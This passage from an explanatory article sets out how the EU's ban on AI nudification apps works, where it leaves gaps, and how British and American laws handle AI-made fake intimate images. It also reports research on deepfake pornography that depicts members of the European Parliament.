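The ban applies to any service that offers its generator to people in the EU, wherever the service is based, but fines may be hard to collect from one outside the EU. A service like ClothOff, which kept operating from outside the EU despite American lawsuits, may ignore the AI Office too.

Such a service still needs European customers to find it, though. On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking whether they had assessed the risk that nudify apps would fuel violence against women and what they were doing to stop people, including children, from downloading illegal apps. Apple and Google have mostly waited for outsiders to find such apps, so a legal duty to look for them could make a real difference.

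The Commission made these requests under the Digital Services Act because Article 5 is aimed at those who supply or use an AI system, not at a shop or search engine that leads people to one. Stanciuc writes that the ban applies "at every level of the chain", but payment firms, web hosts and domain registrars have no specific duties under it. Shultz and colleagues want all of these companies to be required to check whom they serve. Their proposal would put smaller firms under the kind of pressure that made Civitai change its rules.

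Another gap concerns individual users. The regulation forbids "deployers" from using any system, even one with good safeguards, to make the banned material. But the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using AI for a personal, non-professional activity. The ban would therefore cover a business that sold fake nudes to order, but probably not a man who makes one of a colleague on his own phone, although Stanciuc says it covers anyone who uses an app this way.

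Dealing with private users is left to criminal law. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states, by June 2027, to punish people who create sexual fakes and make them accessible to the public, if this is likely to cause serious harm. In some member states, someone who keeps the picture to himself or shows it to two friends may not be committing a crime.

### British and American alternatives

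Britain addresses this gap with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which makes it an offence to create a realistic fake intimate image of an adult without consent, even if the maker never shares it. The offence came into force early in 2026. In December 2025 the government also announced plans to ban the creation and supply of nudify tools, which would make suppliers liable as well as users.

A law that makes creating the image an offence applies even if the person used an open-weight model at home, where there is no provider to fine. It also makes clear to casual users that the act itself is wrong. But the police seldom learn about images that their makers never show anyone, so the law probably serves mainly to deter people and to help victims after someone finds the image on a phone.

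The American TAKE IT DOWN Act applies once a picture is published. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate pictures without consent, including fakes that a reasonable viewer could not tell from real ones. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove a picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, which normally enforces consumer law, can act against platforms that do not comply.

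This law does nothing about a picture that stays private, and a victim has to find the picture before she can report it. Unlike the EU ban, it applies no matter which tool produced the picture, where the tool's developer lives or whether the maker used AI at all. The ban may prevent new pictures, but this law can help a woman get a fake nude taken down from a website.

Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the ban, describes the new approach as "stopping it at source" in a statement quoted in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). Previously, he says, victims had to seek a remedy after discovering a picture. They still have to do so for pictures made before December and for those made with tools the ban fails to stop. EU law requires platforms to deal with illegal content, but Shultz and colleagues point out that it sets no fixed deadline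 for removal, whereas new rules in Britain and the United States require it within 48 hours.

Researchers searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked celebrity pictures and similar material. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, and report that one in six women members is "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography.

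Only eight members of the Parliament, all women, had manipulated sexual pictures online at the time, about 3% of its women. Others appeared only in old search results, some of which may never have led to a picture. For 22 members, Shultz and colleagues found "gateway" pages, which showed a politician's biography or portrait beside a link to a nudify tool. The new ban may not apply to these pages because they contain no fake nudes and generate nothing, even though they direct visitors to tools that make them.
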